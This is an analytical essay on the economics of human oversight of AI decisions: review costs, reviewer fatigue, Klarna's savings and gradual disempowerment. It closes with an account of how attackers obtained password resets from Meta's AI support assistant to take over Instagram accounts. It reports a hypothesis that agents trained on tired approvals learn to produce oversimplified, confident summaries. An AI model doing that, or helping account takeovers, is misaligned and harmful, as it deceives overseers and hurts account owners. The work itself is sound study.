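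(share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84% of the answers it gave without review were right, against about 78% for GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence levels using half of the cases and tested them on the other half. They required enough margin to be fairly sure of reaching 76% on new cases.

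Stronger models have appeared since, but a buyer who compares systems on accuracy alone can still choose the one that needs more human review. At an assumed $20 per review, a hospital group with 10,000 audits a year would spend $78,400 on reviewers with GPT-5.4 and $59,200 with Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.4 was more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 70.9% accurate, but its confidence scores took only five distinct values, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

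These review rates depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption, which they did not measure, that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. Their figures imply that a little over half of the cases Sonnet 5 sent to review were wrong, so reviewers would have to correct about four in five errors without making any right answers wrong. That is far above the catch rates in the coding studies, although a clinician with time to reread a patient's record should do better than someone clicking through commands. The Sonnet 5 arrangement still meets the target if only 67.7% of reviewed cases end up right, while GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%. Better routing therefore saves reviewers' time and allows them to make more mistakes before the system misses its target.

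The reviewers' accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole process. If reviewers get 90% of cases right, and the software does worse even on the answers it is most confident about, no way of dividing the cases between them can get more than 90% right. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, so automating saves little.

Some firms need two cut-offs. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), software accepts cases that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. In the paper's simulations, widening the middle band improves results less and less, because the software already handles the added cases well. How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on how the scores are distributed, so a firm has to use its own data to find where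 widening the band stops being worthwhile.

The firm also has to find out how good its reviewers are, which it can't tell from their decisions alone. A 1% rejection rate could come from alert reviewers when 1% of requests are bad, or from drowsy reviewers when 5% are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that one reviewer's verdict per case can't establish the software's accuracy when the reviewer's reliability is unknown. The firm needs repeated reviews, or an expert to settle a sample of cases, and c should include that cost.

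### When there is too much to read

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, published *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

If the new version was about as long as the old one, it grew by about 48,600 lines a day. To keep up, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. At a more realistic 300 lines an hour, reading everything once would have taken about 1,780 hours, or 223 working days. Twenty people reading full time could barely have kept up, and their work would have cancelled out most of the labour saved.

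Other checks have to take the place of reading. They suit a port like this one because the old program still exists, so engineers can run the same tests on both versions and investigate any difference. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns the code into a working program, also rejects code with many common memory errors. Engineers can then spend their time choosing tests, tracing failures and reading the riskiest parts. However, the hidden mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' study all passed the automatic tests, so a port can still contain mistakes that its tests miss. A disputed benefit claim is harder to check this way because it has no older version known to be right.

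Much ordinary software now gets little human attention. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects in 41% of cases. An automated scanner found security weaknesses in code left to agents at about 3.8 times the rate in code that people wrote alone. The rate in code that people and agents wrote together was only about 1.2 times the human rate, which suggests that much of the difference depends on how people work with the agent. But people may hand agents the projects they care least about, so the comparison doesn't prove that reading the code would have removed the weaknesses.

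People also supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among businesses that build on its models, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Long tasks have more steps than people want to approve one by one, and the people who attempt them may be more experienced and more willing to let the agent work on its own.

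### Keeping reviewers alert, and what it costs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce one another. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer." The person supervising an agent is usually using it to finish her own work. As it runs, she also has to follow its plan, judge each request and foresee the consequences, so she falls back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary. Over time she does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to spot a bad decision.

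The paper also describes a possible feedback loop through training. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward agents for confident, oversimplified summaries, which make careful review even harder. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure whether it is happening.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The evidence is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Regular use of agents had not taught them to catch as many, but they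 seem to have learned quickly from feedback, which most reviewers never get on the errors they let through.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say an explanation can be wrong or can bias the reviewer toward the machine's answer, and no screen design can relieve exhaustion. Others expect better-trained AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that human approval is a poor training signal if the people giving it have stopped paying attention.

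Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the software's output, reserving approvals for decisions that need judgement, planting known errors, and enforcing breaks and rotation. They also want reviewers to do some of the work without AI, and firms to stop rewarding reviewers for volume. The table shows what a few of these would cost for the $3, five-minute payment review, using invented amounts of each measure.

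| Measure | Assumed amount | Added cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides before seeing the software's answer | One extra minute | $0.60 |
| Breaks | Ten minutes in every hour | $0.60 |
| Second reviewer | One case in ten | $0.30 |
| Practice without AI | Half a day every two weeks | $0.16 |
| Planted errors | One case in 50 | $0.06 |

Together, the measures raise the cost of a review from $3 to $4.72. If they lift the catch rate from 35% back to 60%, they prevent another $2 of harm per review across all requests, which barely justifies the extra $1.72. On the riskiest tenth of requests, where 1.6% are wrong, they prevent another $16 per review. The firm's 10% share of that is $1.60, so even there the measures would cost the firm slightly more than they save it.

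Some of the measures in the table have drawbacks besides their cost. Tracking how long each reviewer spends on a case is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff who know they are being timed can leave a case open while they do something else. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that force them to think harder. Planted errors look like the best value. They can keep reviewers alert, and they let the firm measure the catch rate directly, which is hard to do with real errors because 5,000 ordinary requests would contain only about ten.

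### How cutting minutes leads to cutting reviewers

Suppose the payment firm tells its reviewers to spend ten seconds on each request instead of five minutes. A fresh reviewer catches 20% of the wrong requests at that pace. But she handles up to 2,880 requests in an eight-hour day, rather than 96, and her attention fades. If her catch rate falls in the same proportion as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment, she ends up catching about 6%.

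| Stage | Cost of review | Catch rate | Net gain to society | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review | $3.00 | 60% | $1.80 | −$2.52 |
| Ten-second look, fresh reviewer | $0.10 | 20% | $1.50 | $0.06 |
| Ten-second look, tired reviewer | $0.10 | 6% | $0.38 | −$0.05 |
| No reviewer | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The firm gains from every step. The first cut looks almost harmless for society too, because a quick look by an alert person catches a lot for the time it takes. Then fatigue sets in, and the firm tests its reviewers, finds that they miss 94% of the wrong requests, and removes the reviewers. The test accurately measures what people catch in ten seconds at the end of a long run of good requests, but the firm uses it to decide whether human review is useful at all.

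Anthropic's 13.6% has the same limit. It measures how well people approve commands one at a time while busy with a programming task. The result is a good reason to stop asking people to do that, but it is much weaker evidence about a fraud investigator with a file and a telephone. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to different time limits, so it is uncertain how much of the damage comes from haste and how much from repetition or boredom. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," said one of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed.

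Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human oversight in name after losing the ability to scrutinise what machines recommend. They offer a framework but don't estimate how common this is. Doctors who sign insurance refusals within seconds are one likely example. Whether such a signature counts as meaningful human involvement is a legal question.

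Public bodies can have the same problem without a profit motive. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe British police forces that face rising demand with shrinking budgets. They cite a government review that put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year. They doubt that human review can make general-purpose AI safe for police work, because the AI takes over the analysis that the reviewer would need to do to check it. If the AI summarises a witness statement, an officer who reads only the summary can't tell what is missing. There is also no single correct summary, so a force would struggle to define a catch rate. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of such systems until there is adequate evidence.

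Where wrong actions are easier to define, a firm can test whether its reviewers are poor or merely rushed. It can give some of them five minutes per case and normal breaks, keep the others on the ten-second target, and plant 20 errors in each group's work. At the catch rates in the table, the rushed group would find about one of the 20 and the other group about 12. If both groups found only one or two, the firm would have a sound reason to remove the check. Running 1,000 five-minute reviews with 20 errors hidden among them would cost about $3,000.

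## Who keeps the savings

When a firm removes a reviewer, the most visible saving is her pay. Some of that money then pays for software, the remaining staff and mistakes. Owners, employees and customers share the rest. Part of what they share may not be a saving, because someone outside the firm now does the work or takes the loss.

The table below continues the payment example, in which a review costs $3 and an unreviewed request causes $8 of harm on average. The software fee is the 99 cents that Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges per resolved case. The other new amounts are invented.

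| Change, per request | Firm | Software vendor | Customers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's pay ends | +$3.00 | | |
| Software fee of 99 cents; the vendor spends 40 cents to supply it | −$0.99 | +$0.59 | |
| One request in 20 still goes to a person, at $6 | −$0.30 | | |
| Software stops 40% of wrong requests; the reviewer stopped 60% | −$0.16 | | −$1.44 |
| Software mishandles 1% of good requests; each costs the firm $20 and the customer two hours, at $20 an hour | −$0.20 | | −$0.40 |
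| Total | +$1.35 | +$0.59 | −$1.84 |

The firm keeps less than half of the $3 saving. The combined net gain is only 10 cents, because other people lose nearly as much as the firm and the vendor gain. But if the software stopped as many wrong requests as the reviewer did, the combined net gain would be $1.70, which is most of the saving.

Both totals hold only if the reviewer soon finds equally valuable work. If her next job is worth a fifth less, the 10-cent gain becomes a 50-cent loss.

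### What Klarna saved

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has published more about its savings than most companies. The newsletter Fintech Takes examined the figures in Klarna's filing for a US share listing. Customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall, from 2022 to 2023, came before Klarna launched its AI assistant in February 2024.

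Klarna also reported that service costs fell from 32 cents per purchase in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, according to CX Dive, a trade publication. The figure would also fall if shoppers needed help less often, so it doesn't show how much it costs for a person or a machine to handle a case.

Other claims allow a rough estimate of the saving per conversation. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations per agent. By November 2025, CXM (2025) reported, Klarna's chief executive said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. If that is one year's saving, it comes to about $70,000 per agent and, at the first month's rate, about $1.80 per conversation. Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution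 pricing* gives $10 to $15 as the usual cost of a case handled by a person, without showing where the figure comes from. Klarna's assistant takes the easy questions, and a firm that expected to save $10 on each of those would save much less.

The remaining employees seem to have received much of the savings. Klarna's headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, while average pay rose by 60%. The smaller staff would have cost 47% less at the old average pay but cost only about 16% less after the rise, so roughly two-thirds of the potential saving went to the people who stayed. Some of the rise must come from a change in the mix of staff, because Klarna now employs a larger share of technical workers.

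Klarna's shareholders had to wait for a profit. Its *Annual Report 2025* shows a net loss of 1.3 billion kronor, with operating expenses up 4%, mainly because of share-based pay and exchange rates. Credit losses rose by 2.5 billion kronor, several times the $60 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna made a net profit of $9 million on revenue of $1.04 billion. These profits are a poor measure of the gains from automation, because a lender's profits depend far more on whether borrowers repay than on how it staffs its customer service chat.

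### What the software vendor takes

Intercom charges 99 cents, a third of the reviewer's $3. Its rival Zendesk charges $1.50 for each case a customer commits to in advance and $2.00 otherwise, according to *Intercom Fin vs Zendesk AI Pricing* by My AskAI, a competitor of both. At $2.00, the firm in the table would keep only 34 cents.

The definition of a resolved case matters as much as the price. My AskAI says Intercom charges when a customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for a person, even if the answer didn't help. Abbas (2026), also writing for a competitor, adds in *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* that the charge applies when a customer doesn't reply for 24 hours. If a fifth of the billed customers had given up, each real resolution would cost $1.24.

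This kind of pricing gives the vendor a reason to make it hard to reach a person. It is also poorly suited to security. An impostor who has just obtained someone else's password doesn't ask to speak to a person, so the vendor would count the theft as a success and charge for it.

Some vendors charge per conversation instead, as Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* notes. The vendor then earns the same whether or not the customer gives up, but the firm also pays for failures. A firm could also require the vendor to refund the fee and cover part of the loss whenever a resolved case turns out to be fraud. A vendor that agreed to this would presumably charge more than 99 cents.

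### How much reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a firm's cost saving that reaches its customers as lower prices. It depends on how much competition the firm faces and on who else gets the same saving.

Suppose many firms sell an identical service that costs $10 to provide, including a normal return for their owners, and competition holds the price at $10. All of them then adopt software that cuts the cost to $8. A firm that still charges $10 loses its customers to one that charges $9.90, and firms keep undercutting one another until the price reaches $8 and buyers get the whole $2 saving. If only one firm has the software, it can charge a little under $10 and keep nearly all of the saving until its rivals cut their costs too.

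Now suppose there is only one seller, and it loses 1,000 customers for every dollar it adds to the price. It would have 20,000 customers if the service were free and none at $20. Economists call this straight-line demand.

| Cost | Most profitable price | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| $8 | $14 | 6,000 | $36,000 |

The cost fell by $2 and the price by $1, so half of the saving reached buyers. The seller stops at $14 because a further cut would attract new customers but also lower the price for the 6,000 it already has. At $13 it would earn less, only $35,000. When demand is a straight line, the best price is always halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys, so the price falls by half as much as the cost. With other demand curves, buyers can receive more or less than half of the saving.

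Customers may be no better off even if the firm passes on all its savings. In the first table, the firm saves $1.35 per request, while customers and others lose $1.84. If competition forces the firm to pass on the full $1.35, they are still 49 cents worse off per request. With a single seller, they are $1.17 worse off. Everyone gets the discount, but the extra fraud affects only about one request in 2,500, with a loss of $3,600 each time after the firm has paid its share.

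A public agency usually charges nothing for deciding a claim, so it has no price to cut. The savings go to taxpayers or other services, and claimants benefit only if the agency spends some of the money on them.

Klarna's accounts show little sign of lower prices. Klarna took about 2.53 kronor in commission and interest for every 100 kronor of purchases in 2024, and about 2.49 in 2025. Commission, which comes mostly from shops, fell from 1.87 to 1.75 kronor, but higher interest offset more than half of that drop. Klarna was also selling more long-term loans and had sold its checkout business, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of cheaper customer service. It suggests any benefit to shops and shoppers was small.

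### Costs that move elsewhere

A firm's books include the cost of the time its employees spend correcting an error, but not the time its customers spend. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts, and unfreezing each one takes 20 minutes of staff time and two hours of the customer's time. At $30 an hour for staff and $20 for customers, the bank records a cost of $10,000 and its customers bear another $40,000. If the bank halves its staff time by making each customer wait an extra hour, it saves $5,000 and costs its customers another $20,000.

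Automation can save customers' time as well. Klarna told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82%, that customers now resolved problems in under two minutes on average, and that repeat problems had fallen by 25%. Suppose software saves 99 customers five minutes each and wastes two hours of the hundredth's time. Together, the 100 customers still save more than six hours. At $20 an hour, the time the 99 save is worth about $1.65 per request, which turns the near-zero total in the first table into a clear gain. This is probably the best argument for automating routine requests, and firms that look only at wages will miss it. They will also miss that it would cost little to give the hundredth customer a person to call.

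Work can also move to another firm. Suppose an insurer stops reviewing 1,000 refusals of medical claims at $10 each and saves $10,000. The software wrongly refuses 50 more claims than before, and hospital staff spend three hours appealing each one, at $50 an hour. The appeals cost the hospitals $7,500, so the insurer and hospitals together save only $2,500, before counting any harm to patients. A contractor paid a share of the value of refused claims makes money even from wrongful refusals. Similarly, an email provider that resets a password for a thief makes work for the banks, shops and phone companies where the thief uses the account.

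### Displaced workers and the national figures

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate two effects of automation on workers. Software takes over tasks that people did, which reduces the demand for their labour. It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and spending and leads firms to hire people for other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call software that is only slightly better than the people it replaces a "so-so technology". It displaces as much labour as much better software would but raises productivity only a little, so it is more likely to leave workers worse off.

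Removing reviewers can be either kind. In the first table, software displaces $3 of labour. When it stops 40% of wrong requests, the world gains only 10 cents, so the technology is so-so. When it stops 60%, the gain is $1.70. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was much better than the people it replaced. The firm in the table gains almost as much either way, $1.35 at 40% and $1.51 at 60%, so a manager could install so-so software and sincerely believe it was a great success.

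Workers are receiving a shrinking share of US income. In the third quarter of 2026, employees got 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees receive less than half, and corporate profits have reached a record share.

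Labor's share in businesses outside farming, which is measured separately, fell from 55.3% at the beginning of 2025 (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter alone (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Pay rose 2.6%, which the economist Gregory Daco said was flat or slightly down after inflation (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

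Automated review is unlikely to explain this. One percent of US national income is about $330 billion a year, or 5,500 times the $60 million that Klarna says it saved. Companies would have to remove reviewers on an enormous scale for the effect to show up in the national total.

The timing also doesn't fit, because most of the fall in labour's share of business income from 63.9% in early 2000 came before anyone used a language model to approve a payment. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) found that the latest fall resembles those in earlier business cycles and came from changes within industries, with little or nothing due to output moving between them. Automation could cause falls within industries, but so could higher profit margins or weaker unions. Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older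 automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, points to labour's weaker bargaining position.

Labour's share of national income can fall even when workers earn more. If national income grows from 100 to 120 and pay grows from 60 to 62, labour's share drops from 60% to about 52%. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, questions the natural inference that income has moved from workers to owners, and notes that some of the decline may come from how statisticians classify the income of business owners who also work.

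None of this rules out automation as a cause of particular job losses. To find out who keeps the savings from removing reviewers, researchers would need to compare prices, pay and profits at firms that removed them with those at similar firms that did not.

### What competition does to a careful firm

Two hypothetical firms sell the same service for $10, which is also what it costs them to provide. Of that, $3 is the review from the payment example, and buyers cannot see whether it takes place. One firm drops the review, which saves $3 per request but adds 48 cents in mistakes. Its cost falls to $7.48, and it cuts its price to $9. The other firm can lose its customers, match the new price at a loss of $1 per request, or drop its own review.

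Once both have dropped the review, competition pushes the price down to $7.48. Buyers pay $2.52 less, but they and third parties suffer another $4.32 of harm. Together they are $1.80 worse off, which equals the review's benefit minus its cost.

George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain the logic in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down again. Buyers likewise won't pay extra for a review they can't see.

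The same process is beneficial when the review costs more than the harm it prevents. If the reviewer stopped only 20% of wrong requests, her $3 review would prevent $1.60 of harm. A competitor that undercut the careful firm by dropping the review would then leave buyers and third parties together $1.40 better off.

Letting buyers see the quality helps them avoid harm to themselves, but it doesn't solve the problem of harm to outsiders. A buyer who would bear all of the extra $4.32 in harm should be willing to pay $2.52 to avoid it. But if half of that harm falls on people who are not customers, the buyer's own part is $2.16, which is less than $2.52, so even a perfectly informed buyer would choose the careless firm.

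An independent certifier could test the firm by planting errors, as described earlier. Testing 1,000 reviews would cost about $3,000, or 3 cents per request for a firm that handles 100,000 requests a year. The certificate would need to state the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, because even a ten-second look counts as human review. The certifier would also have to plant the errors without warning, and it may not be strict if it depends on the firm for its fees.

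A guarantee may work better. If both firms promise to repay every loss in full, the promise adds $2.88 per request to the careful firm's costs and $7.20 to the careless firm's, because the careless firm lets more fraud through. The careful firm can then undercut its rival, offering the guaranteed service for $12.88 while the careless firm must charge at least $14.68. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Christian Catalini calls this business "liability as a service" and expects the companies that understand the risks and can underwrite them to profit. Catalini and colleagues also predict that profits will shift to whoever can insure an outcome as well as produce it.

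The guarantee has to be believable, and it isn't if one bad year would bankrupt the firm. Buyers also have to understand what they get for paying $12.88 instead of $7.48 without a guarantee, and many will choose the lower price.

Errors also cost the firm directly, most obviously when customers leave. Suppose the firm loses $500 of future profit whenever a customer suffers a theft. Its loss per wrong request rises from $400 to $900, or 22.5% of the harm, still far below the 62.5% at which it would keep the reviewer. Losing customers can push a firm to fix obviously bad service, and Klarna went back to hiring service staff in 2025. This pressure works less well for rare errors that most customers never experience.

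### Pressure across a whole economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to do the work. Workers can strike or refuse, and their wages let them decide as consumers what firms produce. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose this influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

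By one account, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and may become uncompetitive. Software can be copied in a day, while an expert takes years to train, so investors prefer firms that rely on software. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on staff and face few equivalent costs on AI. People who expect their work to be automated stop learning the skills for it, which makes automation more likely. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of more automation. Eventually, people might still be rich but have little say over the economy, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food.

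In Akerlof's market for lemons, a careful firm loses because buyers can't see its quality, so making quality visible can save it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better decisions than people in most areas. If they are right, making quality visible would speed up the removal of human reviewers. Certification and guarantees protect good decisions, whoever makes them, so they protect human judgment only while it improves the result.

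Evidence that firms drop useful checks to save money supports only the first step of the argument. The later steps require AI to outperform people across nearly the whole economy and governments to fail to respond. The paper argues for these steps but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also treats labour's share of US income as having stayed around 60% for over a century, although the share has fallen since 2000. The theory would predict a falling share, but this fall began too early for AI to have started it.

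Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and pass laws. He thinks it would be historically strange for a society to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This doesn't comfort him much, since he expects major social conflict as AI spreads. He bases his case on historical analogies, which he offers as illustrations, not forecasts.

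Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, replying that people would need the state to protect their economic power while the companies gaining from AI were using their money to influence it. In the two-firm example, a law that required both firms to keep the review would end the undercutting at once, because neither could offer the service for $7.48. Both firms might welcome the law, but the vendor collecting 99 cents a case would not, nor would a third firm that sold the same service from a country without such a law.

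## Fraud losses that fall on people outside the firm

In the payment example, a firm that paid for a tenth of the harm dropped a reviewer who was worth keeping. The share that real firms bear varies widely, and it can be especially low in account takeover, where an outsider gains control of someone's existing account. The account holder loses her photographs, her messages and perhaps her savings, and her friends may get requests for money in her name, while the firm that let the thief in keeps its own money and systems.

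In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson made the general argument that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure systems as weak technology, although the common view was that stronger firewalls and better intrusion detection would solve the problem. He took one example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer user might happily pay $100 for software that keeps viruses off her own machine, but she would hardly pay $1 to keep criminals from using it to attack Amazon, because she would get none of the benefit, even if the $1 prevented more harm. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) wrote that incentives were becoming as important as technical design, because modern systems join machines whose owners have different interests.

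Firms can also buy too much security. Suppose a burglar robs each of two shops once a year, taking $1,000 each time, and an $800 alarm makes him rob the other shop instead. The first owner to buy an alarm saves $200. The second owner, who now suffers both burglaries, buys one too. The burglar goes back to robbing each shop once a year, and the owners have spent $1,600 without preventing any burglaries. Firms therefore tend to buy too much security that only diverts thieves, and too little that stops thieves from using the firm to reach other people.

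### When one firm's protection depends on another's

An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) used this example in *Interdependent Security* to study firms whose safety depends partly on what other firms do. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* gives computer networks as another example.

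In this invented example, two companies, A and B, have linked computer systems. A break-in would cost either of them $1 million. Each has a weak identity check at its help desk, which creates a 20% chance a year of a break-in at that company and a separate 15% chance of one at its partner. A proper check costs $180,000 a year. It stops intruders at the company's own help desk but not those who arrive through the partner. The table shows each company's expected yearly cost.

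| | B protects | B stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A: $180,000; B: $180,000 | A: $330,000; B: $200,000 |
| A stays exposed | A: $200,000; B: $330,000 | A: $320,000; B: $320,000 |

If B protects itself, A should too, because it would lose $180,000 rather than $200,000. If B stays exposed, A does better to stay exposed as well, because it would lose $320,000 rather than $330,000. Both situations are stable, but the companies together lose $640,000 when both stay exposed and $360,000 when both protect themselves.

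The value of a company's own protection, before its cost, is

u × H if the partner is protected, and u × (1 − v) × H if it is not

Securing its help desk is worth uH to company A if its partner B is secure, and u(1 − v)H if B is exposed, where u is the chance of a break-in through A's own help desk, v is the chance of one through B, and H is the loss. The value to A falls from $200,000 to $170,000 when B is exposed, because an intruder who has already shut A down through B can't do so again. With ten exposed partners it would be about $39,000, and with twenty it would be under $8,000. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a firm's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

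The two companies could avoid the bad outcome with a contract. A large customer could also insist that A install the check, and B would then install it too out of self-interest.

The model suits an intrusion that halts a whole company, like the one at Clorox, much better than it suits a series of small thefts. One condition the National Academies list for this kind of underinvestment is that damages don't accumulate, as with a plane, which can crash only once. A bank, though, can lose money from a thousand accounts in a thousand separate thefts, and closing its own weak point prevents the same number of them whatever its partners do.

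### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the worldwide launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. The assistant could do some tasks itself, including resetting passwords, and typically replied in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. The company said that most users who gave feedback reported a good experience.

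Outsiders then used the assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that a person who was locked out could ask for a password reset link by email. The system failed to confirm that the email address belonged to the account, and sent links to unconnected addresses. Meta wrote that the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code.

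The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery by Meta to 31 May. The thefts may have started earlier and ended later. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that messages on the chat service Telegram suggested the weakness was several months old. Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, but Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, noted reports of takeovers in the days that followed.

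Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225 and planned to notify them on 19 June. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta considers this an upper bound, because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but Maine and Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population, had only 67 of them, or 0.3%. Either the total includes people in other countries or the thieves targeted relatively few people in those two states.

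Reports also differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts. Meta says the hackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said they bypassed it entirely, and Tangermann also reported a bypass. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it. Meta's version seems more likely, since hackers have little reason to understate what they can do. The contrary reports may have confused the one-time code in the reset process with a second factor.

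### Who gained and who lost

| Party | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cheaper support, by an unknown amount | The clean-up, and some of its reputation |
| Users with genuine problems | Answers in seconds | The assistant, once Meta disabled it |
| Owners of stolen accounts | None | Control of the account, private messages, time |
| Their contacts and followers | None | Exposure to scams and false posts under a name they trust |
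| Thieves | Accounts to sell or deface | Little, unless someone identifies them |
| Buyers of stolen names | A desirable username, perhaps briefly | What they paid, if Meta returns the account |

The thieves defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader with pro-Iranian images. They also took short usernames, which collectors prize, and claimed they were worth more than half a million dollars in total. Ordinary accounts are worth much less. Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), from a lawsuit over earlier Facebook takeovers, cites a dark-web price of $50 to $75. Selling all 20,225 accounts at $75 each would have brought in about $1.5 million. Many owners would presumably value fifteen years of photographs at much more than $75.

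Meta wrote that it didn't know what personal information the intruders had seen, if any. They could have read private messages and found birth dates, phone numbers and linked accounts. Earlier takeovers provide better evidence of what thieves do with such access. *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), a letter to Meta from 41 attorneys general of US states and the District of Columbia, describes thieves who charged thousands of dollars to stored credit cards, or posed as a friend in need and asked for money from the victim's contacts, who could not have protected themselves by choosing a better password.

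Public lawyers also spent time on complaints that Meta's own staff might have settled. New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023, and 128 in January 2024 alone. "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company," the attorneys general wrote to Meta.

Meta's shares fell more than 5% after the news, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Even at Meta's March 2024 value of $1.3 trillion, this would be $65 billion, or about $3.2 million for each affected account, far more than the thefts could plausibly have cost. Investors were already worried about Meta's spending on AI, and they may have taken the failure as a sign that the spending was going badly. Either way, the fall in Meta's value did not compensate the victims.

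Meta probably owes the victims very little. It offered them no identity-theft protection, according to the Maine listing. The terms of service quoted in Isgur's complaint cap Meta's total liability to a user at $100 or the amount she paid in the past year, whichever is greater. Most users pay nothing. If the same cap applied to the Instagram victims and all of them won the maximum, Meta would owe about $2 million, which it earned in roughly eight minutes in 2023. If an owner lost $4,000, Meta would bear 2.5% of the loss. If only one such owner in ten made a claim, Meta would bear an average of 0.25%.

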